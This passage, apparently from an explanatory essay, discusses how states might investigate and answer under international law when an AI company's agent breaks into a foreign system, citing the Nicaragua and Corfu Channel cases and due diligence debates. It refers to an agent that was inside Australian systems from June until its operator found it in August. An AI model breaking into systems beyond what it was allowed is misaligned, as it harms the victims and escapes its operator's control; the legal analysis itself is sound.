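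A narrower exchange could reduce how much the governments have to disclose. The victim would give a neutral examiner the times and addresses from its logs, and the examiner would search the operator's records for matches and inspect only the runs that produced them. Each government would learn the result without seeing the other's full records. The examiner would still need to know that the records were complete, and both sides would have to choose a person or institution for the role before an incident, since they are unlikely to agree on one during it.

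### When a state answers for a company's agent

Even a complete investigation may find that a company broke into a foreign system by mistake. The company's home state is generally responsible for the break-in only if it instructed, directed or controlled the company, or later adopted the break-in as its own. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in 1986, when it held that funding, training and arming the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for everything the rebels did. A subsidy or a defence contract would therefore not be enough to make a state responsible for an AI company's accident.

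Location is even weaker evidence. In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed that an attack's apparent origin in a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusers should substantiate their claims.

A state can also be at fault for failing to act, under a principle called due diligence. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The court held Albania responsible, without deciding who had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The judges allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the territory where better evidence might be found. Britain withheld some of its naval orders as secret, and the court did not hold that against it.

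Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule for computer networks. France and Germany have said it is, but Britain argued in 2021 that states had not yet established it as binding law. Where the rule applies, a state's responsibility depends on what it knew or should have known. The United States could hardly have stopped an intrusion in June that OpenAI did not discover until August. If Australia had found the agent first and told the US government that an American company's software was still inside Australia's systems, the United States would have found it much harder to defend ignoring the message.

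Warning the operator's government therefore has a legal use as well as a practical one. The victim can demand that the government stop the agent and preserve the evidence, and can hold the government accountable if it refuses, without having to claim that it ordered the attack.
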